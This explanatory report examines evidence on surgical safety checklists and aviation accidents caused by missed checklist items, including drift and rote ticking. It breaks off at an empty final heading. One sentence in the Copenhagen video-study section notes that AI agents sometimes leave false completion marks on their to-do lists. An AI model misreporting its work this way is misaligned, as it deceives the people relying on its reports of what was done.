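Scotland introduced the WHO list between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety program, with local leaders, staff training and charts in the operating suites showing how often teams used the list. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), analyzed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014. The death rate fell by only 0.003 percentage points a year before the program, by 0.069 points a year during the introduction and by 0.019 points a year afterward. By 2014 it was 0.46 percent, compared with the 0.72 percent predicted from the earlier trend, a relative reduction of 36.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 17.9 to 55.2).

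Among 5.8 million patients admitted without an operation, deaths did not fall in the same way. This makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation, but other improvements confined to surgery could still have contributed, such as the program's efforts to prevent wound infections and blood clots after operations. Ramsay and colleagues had only summary data, so they could not adjust for each patient's risk, and they accept that their analysis cannot establish a cause. Their estimate assumes that the flat trend would have continued for years.

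The Scottish and Ontario results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Deaths in Ontario fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods centered nine months apart. At the rate deaths fell in Scotland while the checklist was being introduced, the drop over nine months would have been about 0.05 points. The two studies counted deaths differently, so this comparison is rough, but Ontario's result is consistent with the first months of a decline like Scotland's. Ontario's three-month comparison could not show whether its decline continued.

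Researchers invited every hospital in South Carolina to join a twelve-step program that included adapting the checklist to local conditions, trying it on a small scale, and observing and coaching the teams. Fourteen hospitals, which performed nearly 40 percent of the state's inpatient surgery, completed it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared them with the rest of the state. The death rate after surgery in the 14 hospitals fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while the rate in the other 44 rose from 3.5 to 3.71 percent (Mathias, 2017). The researchers put the relative reduction at 22 percent.

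Part of that 22 percent comes from the rise in the other hospitals' death rate, since the rate at the 14 hospitals fell by 16 percent. In the BMJ debate, Urbach and Dimick also noted that the program had no overall effect on deaths in the state. They argued that hospitals able to finish a long voluntary program differ in many ways from those that drop out or never start, and that these differences, rather than the checklist, may explain the gap in deaths.

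### Later reviews and trials

Reviewers have had few strong studies to work with. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) gathered 25 studies of the WHO checklist, two of them randomized trials. A later attempt to pool randomized trials of surgical checklists found three, with 6,060 patients in total, and all three had weaknesses in blinding and in concealing who would get the checklist. *Safety of surgery* rated the quality of meta-analyses of the WHO checklist, and its May 2023 search found only three to assess. Meta-analyses of observational studies find fewer deaths and complications, but pooling many before-and-after comparisons doesn't remove a bias they share.

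Recent work has mostly tried to improve or extend the list. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes how two academic hospitals redesigned and reintroduced theirs. Teams then completed more items and followed the list more faithfully, and an exploratory analysis suggested fewer serious complications. In Norway, Anette Storesund and colleagues supplemented the WHO list with the SURPASS lists for care before and after the operation. HCPLive's *Surgical checklists improve patient outcomes* reports that complications, reoperations and readmissions fell in this nonrandomized trial.

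A large randomized trial of whether a surgical checklist saves lives was still being prepared in 2025. That April, the University of Birmingham (2025) registered SurgPASS, a pilot trial of a checklist for use before surgery, with hospitals in Benin, Ghana, India, Nigeria and Rwanda. According to the registration, *Reducing Deaths After Surgery in Low- and Middle-income Countries*, the pilot randomizes patients in groups rather than individually and tests whether a full-scale trial is feasible.

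Surgical checklists probably reduce deaths modestly, perhaps by 10 to 20 percent, in hospitals that introduce them with care. That estimate fits the studies better than a halving of deaths or no effect. The evidence that checklists reduce complications is stronger, mainly because of the Norwegian trial.

### What produces the benefit?

If the list works by catching omitted steps, complications linked to those steps should fall most. The Norwegian trial only partly supports this idea. Infections overall fell from 6.0 to 3.4 percent and serious bleeding from 2.3 to 1.2 percent, and the list addresses both. But infections of the surgical wound, which antibiotics before the incision help to prevent, fell only from 2.2 to 1.5 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Pneumonia and urinary infections each fell by about half, although few items on the list bear on them directly. Catching a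 few omitted steps can't easily explain such a broad improvement.

Better communication could have broader effects, since a team that has discussed the risks may respond sooner to many kinds of trouble. Clinicians in the eight-hospital study rated teamwork and safety more highly after their hospitals adopted the checklist, and patients' results improved more where the ratings rose more. Haynes and Gawande report a similar link in South Carolina, where communication improved by 12 percent and coordination by 3 percent in hospitals that completed the program. These are correlations, and a good manager could improve both teamwork and surgical results without a checklist.

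In Norway, Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in safety culture, even though complications fell sharply. Staff said the checklist helped them handle complex situations, and the researchers noticed teams pausing, introducing themselves and holding briefings. People may change what they do in the operating room before their general attitudes change. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a 2022 review, notes that few studies describe how teams carry out the checklist or relate this to its effects, which is the information needed to settle the question.

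The training, coaching and attention that accompany a checklist may matter as much as the checklist itself. The VA hospitals, Scotland and South Carolina all ran substantial programs and reported clear reductions in deaths. Ontario relied mainly on a reporting requirement and reported no clear reduction. Haynes and Gawande write that they "do not disagree" with the criticism that a checklist's effect can't be separated from that of the program around it, and that studies may simply identify the teams most able to improve. They add that motivated teams still need a tool.

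Michigan hospitals set out to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins in intensive care, and the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. The program became famous for its checklist, which was one part of a larger effort. The program also had a narrower goal than the WHO list. It used a few known steps to prevent one kind of infection, so it is easier to believe that catching omissions helped directly.

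A trial can separate the effect of a checklist program from the effect of being measured. In *A Perioperative Quality Improvement Program for Cesarean Delivery in Ethiopia*, all the hospitals collected data throughout, and groups of them started the program at randomly chosen times. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the program, a trial would have to give every hospital the same training and coaching but give the checklist only to some, chosen at random.

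## Why do pilots miss errors while running the checklist?

Airline crews run several checklists on every flight, covering settings that can cause a crash if they are wrong. Even so, three crashes between 1987 and 2008 killed 431 people after the crew missed a wrong setting.

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, hit a light pole beyond the runway and crashed. Only one of the 155 people on board survived, and two people on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which included a flap check. After a change of runway, the first officer had checked the charts to see whether the airplane was light enough for the new, shorter one. The captain had also missed a turn while taxiing. A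 warning should have sounded during the takeoff run, but the warning system had no electrical power. According to an NTSB summary, investigators traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker but found no fault in it.

On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, with its pressurization selector on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, recount that the crew did not return it to automatic while setting up the cockpit, then missed the wrong setting on both the before-start and after-takeoff checklists. As the airplane climbed, a horn warned that the cabin air was getting too thin. The pilots apparently mistook it for the takeoff warning, which uses the same horn, and they passed out from lack of oxygen. The airplane flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed,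 killing all 121 people on board.

The Northwest crew never ran the checklist that covered their error, while the Helios crew ran two and still missed theirs. The crash of Spanair flight 5022 in Madrid involved both kinds of failure, and the cockpit voice recording shows when each happened.

### The Spanair crash, step by step

On August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 taxied out with its flaps correctly set at 11 degrees. At the runway the crew noticed that an outside temperature probe was reading far too high, so they went back to the stand, where technicians disconnected the probe's heater. The crew had retracted the flaps by then and needed to set them again. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, reported in 2011, in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, that the crew then missed four chances to get the flaps right:

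1. After engine start, the first officer normally moved the flap lever when the captain asked for it. A colleague remembered this captain as a pilot who always asked. This time he did not, and the first officer left the lever alone.
2. The flaps were the last of nine items on the "After Start" checklist. The first officer read eight. Before he could read the ninth, the captain told him to request permission to taxi, and neither pilot went back to it.
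3. The "Taxi" checklist ended with a briefing that included the flap setting. The crew left it out, perhaps because they had already held one during the first taxi. An earlier item involved a light that stays off when the slats are retracted, but neither pilot remarked on it.
4. As the airplane turned onto the runway, the first officer ran the final items aloud. He read "eleven", the planned flap setting, from one panel. Moments later he said "eleven" again, when he should have been reading the actual position from the flap indicator. The flaps were at zero. The captain was lining up the airplane and had to look outside, so he could not check the answer.

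The takeoff warning should have sounded when the crew advanced the throttles, but it did not, and investigators never established why. The same relay serves the warning and the probe heater. CIAIAC found that the relay's heater contacts had fused together at some point, but its tests showed that this would not have disabled the warning. After the Detroit crash, the manufacturer had recommended testing the warning before every flight, but Spanair's checklists, inherited from another airline, did not require this.

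The airplane began to stall as it left the ground. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice repeating "stall". CIAIAC suggests that they were convinced the flaps were set because the takeoff warning had not sounded. The airplane was in the air for ten seconds, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

Other crews have begun a takeoff without flaps and avoided a crash. In 2005 a Boeing 737 left Washington without takeoff flaps, and the first officer noticed and moved the lever in time. In 2007 an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and the crew regained control. In both cases a tripped circuit breaker had disabled the warning. CIAIAC found that, since maintenance the night before, the system on the MD-83 had been acting as though the airplane were in flight.

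A crew that hears the warning normally abandons the takeoff, which is why the warning had failed in all these cases. Accident reports therefore describe only the omissions that got past every defense. Researchers have to observe ordinary flights to learn how often crews miss things on them.

### Sixty ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines for his study with Dismukes. He studied each airline's manual beforehand and noted every departure from it he saw, however small. The researchers call these "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot who delays a routine callout to listen to a controller may have chosen well.

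Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 314 involved operating the airplane, such as setting a system wrongly. Another 391 involved monitoring, most often a late or missing callout. The remaining 194 involved checklists:

| What the crew did | Times seen | Times trapped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a do-verify list as a read-do list | 48 | 1 | A pilot skipped the setup from memory and went straight to the list |
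| Answered without looking, or contrary to fact | 43 | 7 | A captain answered "closed" for the doors while a cargo door was open |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 | Pilots checked the hydraulic switches but not the gauges |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 | A captain called for the taxi list as the airplane neared a runway intersection |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 | A captain completed the approach list without taking out the card |
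| Did not start the list | 13 | 10 | A first officer forgot to call for the list after takeoff |

The 42 incomplete items include missed steps, but also answers in the wrong words (such as "set" where the procedure called for a number) and checklists that nobody declared complete.

Dismukes and Berman stress that crews did most things correctly, and they put the rate of deviation at probably well under 1 percent of opportunities. The rate depends on how one counts opportunities. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. If each counts as one opportunity, the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be a rate of about 1.6 percent. The rate falls below 1 percent if each item counts as several opportunities, since a pilot can fail to answer, fail to look or use the wrong words. However, a list run from memory counts as only one deviation, even though it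 weakens the check on every item.

Of 518 deviations in a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 2 percent led to further deviations, and about 9 percent put the airplane in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. Only 5 of the 44 deviations in that last group were in checklist use. One would expect this of a backup, since a skipped check does harm only when there is an error for it to catch.

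About a third of the flights had no deviations in checklist use, while one had 13. Crews who made more deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterward (a correlation of 0.54). This suggests that crews differ in how closely they follow the procedure, though difficult conditions on a particular flight could produce the same pattern.

The counts have other weaknesses. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. He noticed more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best, so he probably missed some in the others. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, which is a rough guide. The pilots knew he was watching, and CIAIAC points out that observed crews take special care over procedures. Ordinary flights may well have more deviations than he counted.

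### Seeing what one expects to see

On one of the flights, the first officer read out the item for the auxiliary power unit's bleed air (compressed air from a small engine in the tail). The captain looked at the switch and answered "on", but it was off. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". Pilots expect to see the switch in the right position because they have found it there on almost every earlier flight and may have set it a minute ago. A quick glance may only confirm that expectation. Dismukes and Berman note that a glance of less than about 0.3 seconds is too short to take in the information properly.

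A pilot can also give a wrong answer without looking at all. The captain who answered "closed" while a cargo door was open was looking down at his flight bag. After thousands of repetitions, the answer can become automatic, so that a pilot who hears "doors" says "closed" and may not realize that he hasn't looked.

Pilots can also miss errors when they answer checklist items from memory. Many procedures do not make clear whether a pilot should look at a control again or may rely on the memory of having just set it. Some items, such as whether the ground crew has signaled that its equipment is clear, can only be answered from memory. But because takeoffs are so similar, a pilot can mistake a memory of an earlier flight, perhaps only hours old, for a memory of this one.

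Any of these could explain the second "eleven" in Madrid. CIAIAC favors expectation, and describes the first officer as used to doing the final checks almost automatically. He had also just read the same number from another panel, and the flaps had been at 11 degrees about 40 minutes earlier. The recording doesn't show where he looked, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. The same thing had happened in 1988, when a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth after its crew had confirmed during their checklists that the flaps were set, when they were not.

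Expectation may mislead even pilots who are only watching. Two Northwest first officers saw the Detroit takeoff from other airplanes, and both told investigators that the flaps were extended. One added that this "is normal". The NTSB concluded that the flaps were retracted. The first officers may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have later remembered the usual flap position instead of what they saw.

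Expectation also affects how pilots interpret warnings. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) points out that Boeing 737 crews hear the takeoff warning horn during tests before every flight, but almost never hear the same horn as a warning about cabin pressure. Spanair's pilots regularly practiced for an engine failure on takeoff but not for a stall caused by flaps that weren't extended. CIAIAC thinks this training predisposed the first officer to attribute the airplane's poor climb to an engine failure.

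Pilots can also miss an error when one answer covers several controls, because it may be true of only some of them. At one airline, the single answer "checked" to the item "pressurization" covered four switches and two indicators. Berman and Dismukes imagine how a captain in the Helios crew's position could complete both checklists in good faith. Before engine start, he looks at the landing altitude dial, which is correct, and answers "set". After takeoff, he sees that the pressure gauge has moved off zero and answers "checked". Both times he has looked at something relevant, but not at the selector.

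One of the observed flights came close to repeating the Helios omission. On a few of the airline's 737s, but not most, the first officer had to put the pressurization system into flight mode after engine start. The first officer left this step out, perhaps from habit, and the crew then missed the wrong setting while running two checklists that covered that panel.

### Items that lose their cue

A checklist reminds pilots of the steps on it, but they still have to remember to start it and to return to it after an interruption. Both depend on prospective memory, the kind of memory that fails pilots most often. When something interrupts the list or an item has to wait, the next line on the card no longer reminds the crew to continue, because they have put the card away or moved on to other work.

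*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) describes a pilot who called for the approach checklist early. The crew could not do the last two items yet, so they put them off and later forgot them. One airline's approach checklist required such a delay, because the crew had to stop partway and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The airline revised the checklist during the study.

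In Madrid the crew lost two cues within minutes. The first officer's cue to move the flap lever was a request from the captain, who never made it. The captain then interrupted the checklist just before its last item, so no later item could remind them that it was unfinished. Earlier that day the sequence had worked, and they had taxied out with the flaps set.

Crews also forgot whole lists or remembered them late. One first officer should have called for a checklist at 18,000 feet during the descent but remembered it only at 10,000 feet. Pilots failed to call for 13 lists, and 10 of these omissions were caught, typically because the other pilot suggested running the list. This works when at least one pilot has attention to spare. In Detroit, both pilots were dealing with the runway change and an unfamiliar taxi route.

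Lost cues explain only some of the omissions. Berman saw many omissions by crews who had not been interrupted and had not put anything off. Their attention may have wandered, or they may have confused this run through the list with an earlier one, but an observer cannot see either.

It is unclear whether hurry makes these problems worse. CIAIAC describes a captain impatient to leave after the delay, and an NTSB study of accidents involving crew error found that 55 percent of the flights were running late. In the 2010 study, crews on late flights did not make significantly more deviations, but only 15 of the flights were late, too few to rule out a modest effect. Dismukes and Berman suggest that lateness may do most harm when it combines with other problems, which happens more often in accidents than on ordinary flights.

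### How a do-verify list loses its second check

In the most common checklist deviation, seen in 48 cases, a pilot skipped all or part of the flow, the setup from memory that a do-verify list is meant to confirm, and set the controls while reading the list. This can look harmless because the crew still completed every item and gave the right answers.

But the crew had now gone through each item once instead of twice. Suppose a pilot misses a given switch in 1 flow out of 100, and the checklist catches four out of five misses. The switch then stays wrong on 1 flight in 500. To match that rate using only the list, the pilot's single pass must be five times as reliable as the flow. Reading from a list is probably more reliable than working from memory, but the pilot can still be interrupted or look at a switch without noticing that it is wrong, and there is no later check to catch the mistake.

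Skipping the flow is worse for items that aren't on the checklist, because they don't get done at all. At one airline, the descent flow included the seat belt sign, the pressurization and a scan of the flight instruments for signs of failure. The checklist repeated the first two but not the scan, so a pilot who went straight to the checklist missed the scan.

Pilots have understandable reasons for merging the flow and the checklist into one pass. Berman and Dismukes note that many people struggle to check the same thing carefully twice within a few minutes. Time pressure makes the second pass feel wasteful. One airline's checklist repeated nearly everything in the flow, so it was natural to work straight from the list. In some cases, pilots may have gone back to a procedure that their company had replaced.

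Pilots can also miss errors when one cannot check the other's work. In Madrid, before the engines started, the captain answered several items before the first officer had read them out, so the first officer had little chance to verify the answers. During the final check, the captain could not verify anything. To someone who heard only the words, the two pilots would have seemed to be checking each other.

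Others caught only 1 of these 48 deviations and none of the 17 cases in which a pilot ran a list from memory, but they caught 10 of the 13 failures to start a list. A pilot who is waiting for a list can notice that it has not begun, whereas a list run without the flow or without the card sounds much like one done properly.

### Why so few deviations were trapped

Someone caught 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18 percent. The share caught was 35 percent for deviations in operating the airplane, 14 percent for those in checklist use and 6 percent for those in monitoring. The pilots caught 129, air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11, speaking up when he saw a risk to safety.

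Dismukes and Berman cite other studies that reported much higher rates. Klinect and colleagues watched 314 airline flights in the 1990s and found that crews trapped 36 percent of errors. Thomas and Petrilli found that crews in a flight simulator detected and dealt with 63 percent. Dismukes and Berman point out that a simulator does not fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight or its many opportunities for error. They also counted very minor deviations that other observers probably ignored.

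The number of errors per flight supports the second explanation. Klinect and colleagues recorded 1.84 errors per flight, of which crews trapped about 0.7. Dismukes and Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight, of which crews trapped 2.7. Their crews corrected more per flight, but the percentage is low because the total includes many small departures that nobody corrected. For deviations in operating the airplane, where a mistake is most likely to matter, crews trapped 35 percent, almost the same as Klinect and colleagues' figure for all errors.

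Crews set a system wrongly in 62 cases, and someone trapped the error in 32 of them. This is probably the most useful figure for judging checklists as a defense. It is far better than 18 percent, but the flow, the checklist and the second pilot together still failed to catch almost half of the errors. Not all of these settings were on a checklist, so not every miss was a checklist failure.

Pilots sometimes notice a deviation but don't trap it. When captains were monitoring, they trapped 28 percent of the deviations made by the first officer at the controls, while first officers in the same role trapped only 12 percent of the captain's. First officers may notice less, but they may also hesitate to correct a superior. Berman could not tell from his seat which explanation applied, and the researchers had no chance to ask the crews about particular deviations. In earlier simulator research that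 they cite, pilots who let an error pass most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

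## How do checklists turn into routine ticking?

Checks that people do carefully when a checklist is new can lapse over months and years. People may shorten or drop the check (drift), or they may keep saying the words or ticking the boxes without checking (rote compliance), which is harder to detect.

### The Gulfstream crash at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet overran the runway at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned in a ravine. All seven people aboard died. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) traces the accident to the gust lock, which holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons still to protect them from wind while the airplane is parked. The crew had left the lock on, and when they tried to raise the nose, the controls would not move.

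The crew skipped two checklist items that should have prevented this. One was to release the lock when starting the engines. The other was to check the flight controls after engine start by moving each one as far as it would go in both directions. In the roughly 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the airplane reaching the runway, neither pilot mentioned any of the five checklists due before takeoff.

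The gust lock also restricts the throttles, but tests on other G-IVs showed that the throttles could move three to four times as far as the designers intended, which was enough for the airplane to pick up speed. When the pilot in command found the controls would not move, he said the lock was on, and repeated it six times in 13 seconds. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of his first remark. They began braking after 10 seconds but did not cut the power until 4 seconds later.

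A recorder on the airplane held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. Investigators found a complete control check before only 2 of them. The pilots fully moved one or two of the three sets of controls before another 16 takeoffs, and none before the remaining 158, including the last. The NTSB reports that 98 percent of the 175 earlier takeoffs lacked a complete check (its counts give nearly 99 percent) and concludes that the pilots skipped it intentionally and habitually.

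Investigators had little evidence of why the pilots acted as they did. But a contract pilot who had flown with the pilot in command a few times, several years earlier, recalled that the pilot in command did a complete control check before each flight, though from memory rather than item by item from a list. If that is right, he knew the check and had once done it regularly. That fits a gradual drift away from the check, although he may also have been more careful when flying with a less familiar colleague.

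### Why a crew stops checking

A flight-control check almost always finds that the controls move freely. If a crew forgot to unlock the controls once in 1,000 flights, the check would catch the mistake about once every four years at the Bedford pilots' pace of about 235 flights a year. A crew that skipped the check 175 times would have an 84 percent chance of never having needed it. Each time they skip it, they save a little time and nothing goes wrong, so they come to believe the check is unnecessary. The NTSB gives a similar explanation, that people who never see a check catch anything come to think it less important.

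Colleagues can then learn the shorter routine from each other. The two Bedford pilots had flown together for 84.5 percent of the airplane's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. At a large airline, pilots often fly with someone they have just met, so they need the standard procedure to work together. Two pilots who fly only with each other can gradually depart from it, with neither having reason to find the other's habits odd. Even so, the NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49 percent of which included at least one intentional departure from procedure.

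The company's safeguards did not detect the habit. Its manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and a letter from the owners warned that anyone who willfully disregarded procedures could be fired. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two pilots. The company had passed two outside safety audits. The second, in 2012, found that it had suitable checklists and that its pilots used them properly in annual simulator tests. The auditor did not observe a flight because none was scheduled. Even an auditor on board might have missed the problem, since pilots can do a check properly when someone is watching.

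At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) looked for the same omission in recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), found that crews did only part of the check before 15.6 percent of flights and none of it before 2.0 percent. The Bedford crew was extreme, but many others also shortened the check. The true rate may well be higher, because the data came from operators with a program for monitoring flight data. Only about 1 percent of business operators had one, and they are probably more careful than most.

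The crash seems to have made some crews more careful for a while. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.8 percent before the accident and 1.5 percent after it. It fell to a low of 0.9 percent about five months after the crash but was back at 2.0 percent by December 2015. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the crash, since the rate had been unusually high in January 2013, at 6.3 percent. The share of partial checks did not change significantly. According to NBAA, the final accident report had almost no effect, with crews failing to complete the check on 17.7 percent of flights before its release and 17.6 percent in the three months after.

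In *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, Turner and Huntley (1991) reviewed 21 US accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1986 in which investigators suspected that a checklist was defective or had been misused. In five of them, the crew had not used a checklist at all.

### What surgical records show, and what video shows

At Bedford the crew had stopped doing the check, and the recorder data showed it. In surgery, staff usually still fill in the form, so researchers have to compare the form with what happened in the operating room.

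*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares the checklist items that teams said aloud with those recorded as completed, for 45 gynecological operations in one operating room at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021. An "OR Black Box" in the room recorded video, sound and equipment data. The hospital used a 28-item version of the WHO checklist, which a nurse ticked off on a computer screen. The study counted an item as completed if anyone said it aloud during the right pause. By that standard, teams completed 47 percent of the items (95 percent confidence interval, 43 to 50), while the patients' records showed 89 percent (84 to 94).

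| Item | Said aloud at the right pause | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 100% | 87% |
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Known allergies | 82% | 89% |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 11% | 69% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 7% | 96% |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0% | 96% |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted* | 42% | 100% |
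| Any equipment problems* | 8% | 95% |

*\*As a share of the operations with a sign-out: 36 on video, 42 in the records.*

Some of the gap comes from steps that staff did silently or at another time. Teams checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but almost never said so. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. The video did not show whether patients who needed antibiotics received them. So the 47 percent means that teams did not confirm about half of the items together when the list called for it, not that they skipped half of the safety steps.

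The pattern of ticks suggests rote compliance. In 31 of the 45 records, the sign-in was nearly complete, with 12 of its 15 items ticked every time. In the other 14 records, five items were never ticked. Nurses may have filled in the items in blocks, since ticking each one as the team discussed it would probably have produced a more varied pattern. The records also show 42 sign-outs, while the video shows 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs did not happen. AI agents sometimes leave similar false completion marks on their to-do lists.

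This was a small study in one room, but larger ones also find that teams hold the time-out and leave out much of its content. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, analyzed 7,243 operations at seven North American academic centers. Teams held a time-out in 98.4 percent of them. They covered 31 percent of its prompts when they introduced themselves and 19 percent when they did not. Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *The Operating Room Black Box*, found that teams at one referral center held a time-out in all 3,879 operations but scored 61 percent for how well they covered its content. Different lists and scoring methods may partly explain the large difference between the two studies' scores.

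At one US hospital that had reported 97.6 percent compliance, audio recordings showed that teams carried out the checklist precisely only 73.6 percent of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance* (Singer, Molina and colleagues, 2016) reports that teams used the list as intended in only 3 percent of 207 operations observed in ten South Carolina hospitals between 2011 and 2013. These figures depend heavily on how strictly researchers define proper use, so they don't give a single rate of rote compliance.

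### The pauses and items that teams skip

Teams most often skip the last pause. They held a sign-out in 80 percent of the Copenhagen operations. In the operations that Riley and colleagues analyzed, teams held a debrief, which also comes at the end, 62 percent of the time. In an Australian study, teams used the list at the start of surgery in 99 percent of cases and at the end in 2 percent. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, which cites that study, suggests that staff are unsure when to do the sign-out because it is not tied to a specific event in the patient's care. The time-out has an obvious cue because the surgeon is about to cut. The sign-out also comes after the team has reached its main goal, when people are especially likely to forget a step.

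Fewer people also pay attention at the later stages. In Copenhagen, the average share of staff who stopped other work to take part fell from 86 percent at sign-in to 77 percent at time-out and 66 percent at sign-out. The sign-in figure is probably too high, because the researchers measured it only when someone confirmed the patient's identity, which was the first item.

During each pause, teams nearly always confirm the patient's identity and usually confirm the operation, but they often skip introductions and discussion of what might go wrong. In Copenhagen, the surgeon reviewed the expected critical events in 69 percent of time-outs, and the anesthesia team in 22 percent. Surgeons' attitudes may affect these conversations more than the procedural checks. In the South Carolina study, teams whose surgeons supported the checklist discussed more of the case but did not complete more of the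 procedural checks, according to OR Manager.

Teams in Copenhagen also covered more of the list in longer operations, by about three percentage points for each extra hour between incision and closure. The South Carolina observers saw a similar pattern. Teams may take the list more seriously when an operation seems risky and hurry through it when the work is routine. If so, the check is weakest in operations that staff expect to go smoothly.

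### Do patients do better when teams use the list properly?

*Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) compared teams' checklist scores with the records of 4,581 patients at a Dallas hospital. Patients whose teams scored higher had lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.96; 95 percent confidence interval, 0.94 to 0.98) and slightly shorter stays. The debrief score was also linked to deaths and intensive care admissions.

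These links may arise partly because teams tend to skip the checklist when a patient is in serious trouble. The same doubt applies to a study by van Klei and colleagues, cited in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*. The study found lower odds of death when staff completed the checklist (odds ratio 0.44; 0.28 to 0.70), but no significant difference when they left it incomplete (1.09; 0.78 to 1.52). These results are consistent with the idea that proper use protects patients, but don't prove it.

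### Longer lists and tired users

Hospitals often add items to a checklist to fit local needs. The Copenhagen list had grown from the WHO's 19 items to 28. The typical time-out took about 42 seconds for eight items. Teams covered 40 percent of the 15 sign-in items, 47 percent of the eight time-out items and 57 percent of the five sign-out items. These percentages are only weak evidence that people complete more of a short list. The sign-out figure leaves out the nine operations without a sign-out, and counting those as zero lowers it to about 46 percent. The three pauses also differ in much more than length, so a fair test would give similar teams lists of different lengths for the same pause.

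People may also tire of a checklist because it feels separate from their work. A commentary in the BMJ, quoted in PPAHS's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016), argues that pilots feel their checklists make the flight easier. Surgical staff must finish the time-out before they can operate, so they are likely to see it as extra work unless it clearly saves time later.

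Staff can lose enthusiasm for a checklist and still believe in it. *The Phoenix Rises* (Brindle, 2024) describes a survey of 2,032 surgical team members in which 85 to 95 percent thought the checklist improved safety, communication and teamwork, or would want it used on themselves or their families. But Brindle also reports waning enthusiasm, weak leadership and very little training. Brindle attributes part of the problem to "innovation fatigue", as hospitals adopt one new tool after another and lose interest in each. Brindle promotes re-launching the checklist as the answer, but the survey suggests that persuading staff of its value is not the main difficulty.

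### Do mandates produce empty ticking?

Some critics blame routine ticking on the rules that make checklists compulsory. If managers require a completed form, staff can satisfy them by ticking the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals had to report their checklist use and said it was nearly universal, but deaths there did not clearly fall.

*Improving Compliance With the Surgical Safety Checklist*, a report on a 2025 hospital project in Sudan, compares 50 operative notes from before staff training and new templates with 50 from after. Recorded team introductions rose from 22 to 100 percent, and recorded pulse oximeter checks from 18 to 100 percent. Care may have improved just as much, but a paper audit can't establish whether staff really did the checks. In Copenhagen, most of the records listed introductions that were not on the video.

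Compulsory use need not lead to empty ticking, however. Porter, Narimasu and colleagues (2014) report in *Sustainable, effective implementation of a surgical preprocedural checklist* that adherence improved when a hospital required every team member to take part. At the center studied by Al Abbas and colleagues (2022), debriefs improved after a change in hospital policy. After the change, teams held debriefs in 85 percent of operations, compared with 81 percent over the whole study, and the content score was 71 percent, compared with 66. A rule can improve practice if it covers what people do in the room and someone can see whether they do it. At Bedford, the rule was strict, but nobody outside the crew was checking whether they followed it.

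### What has restored proper use

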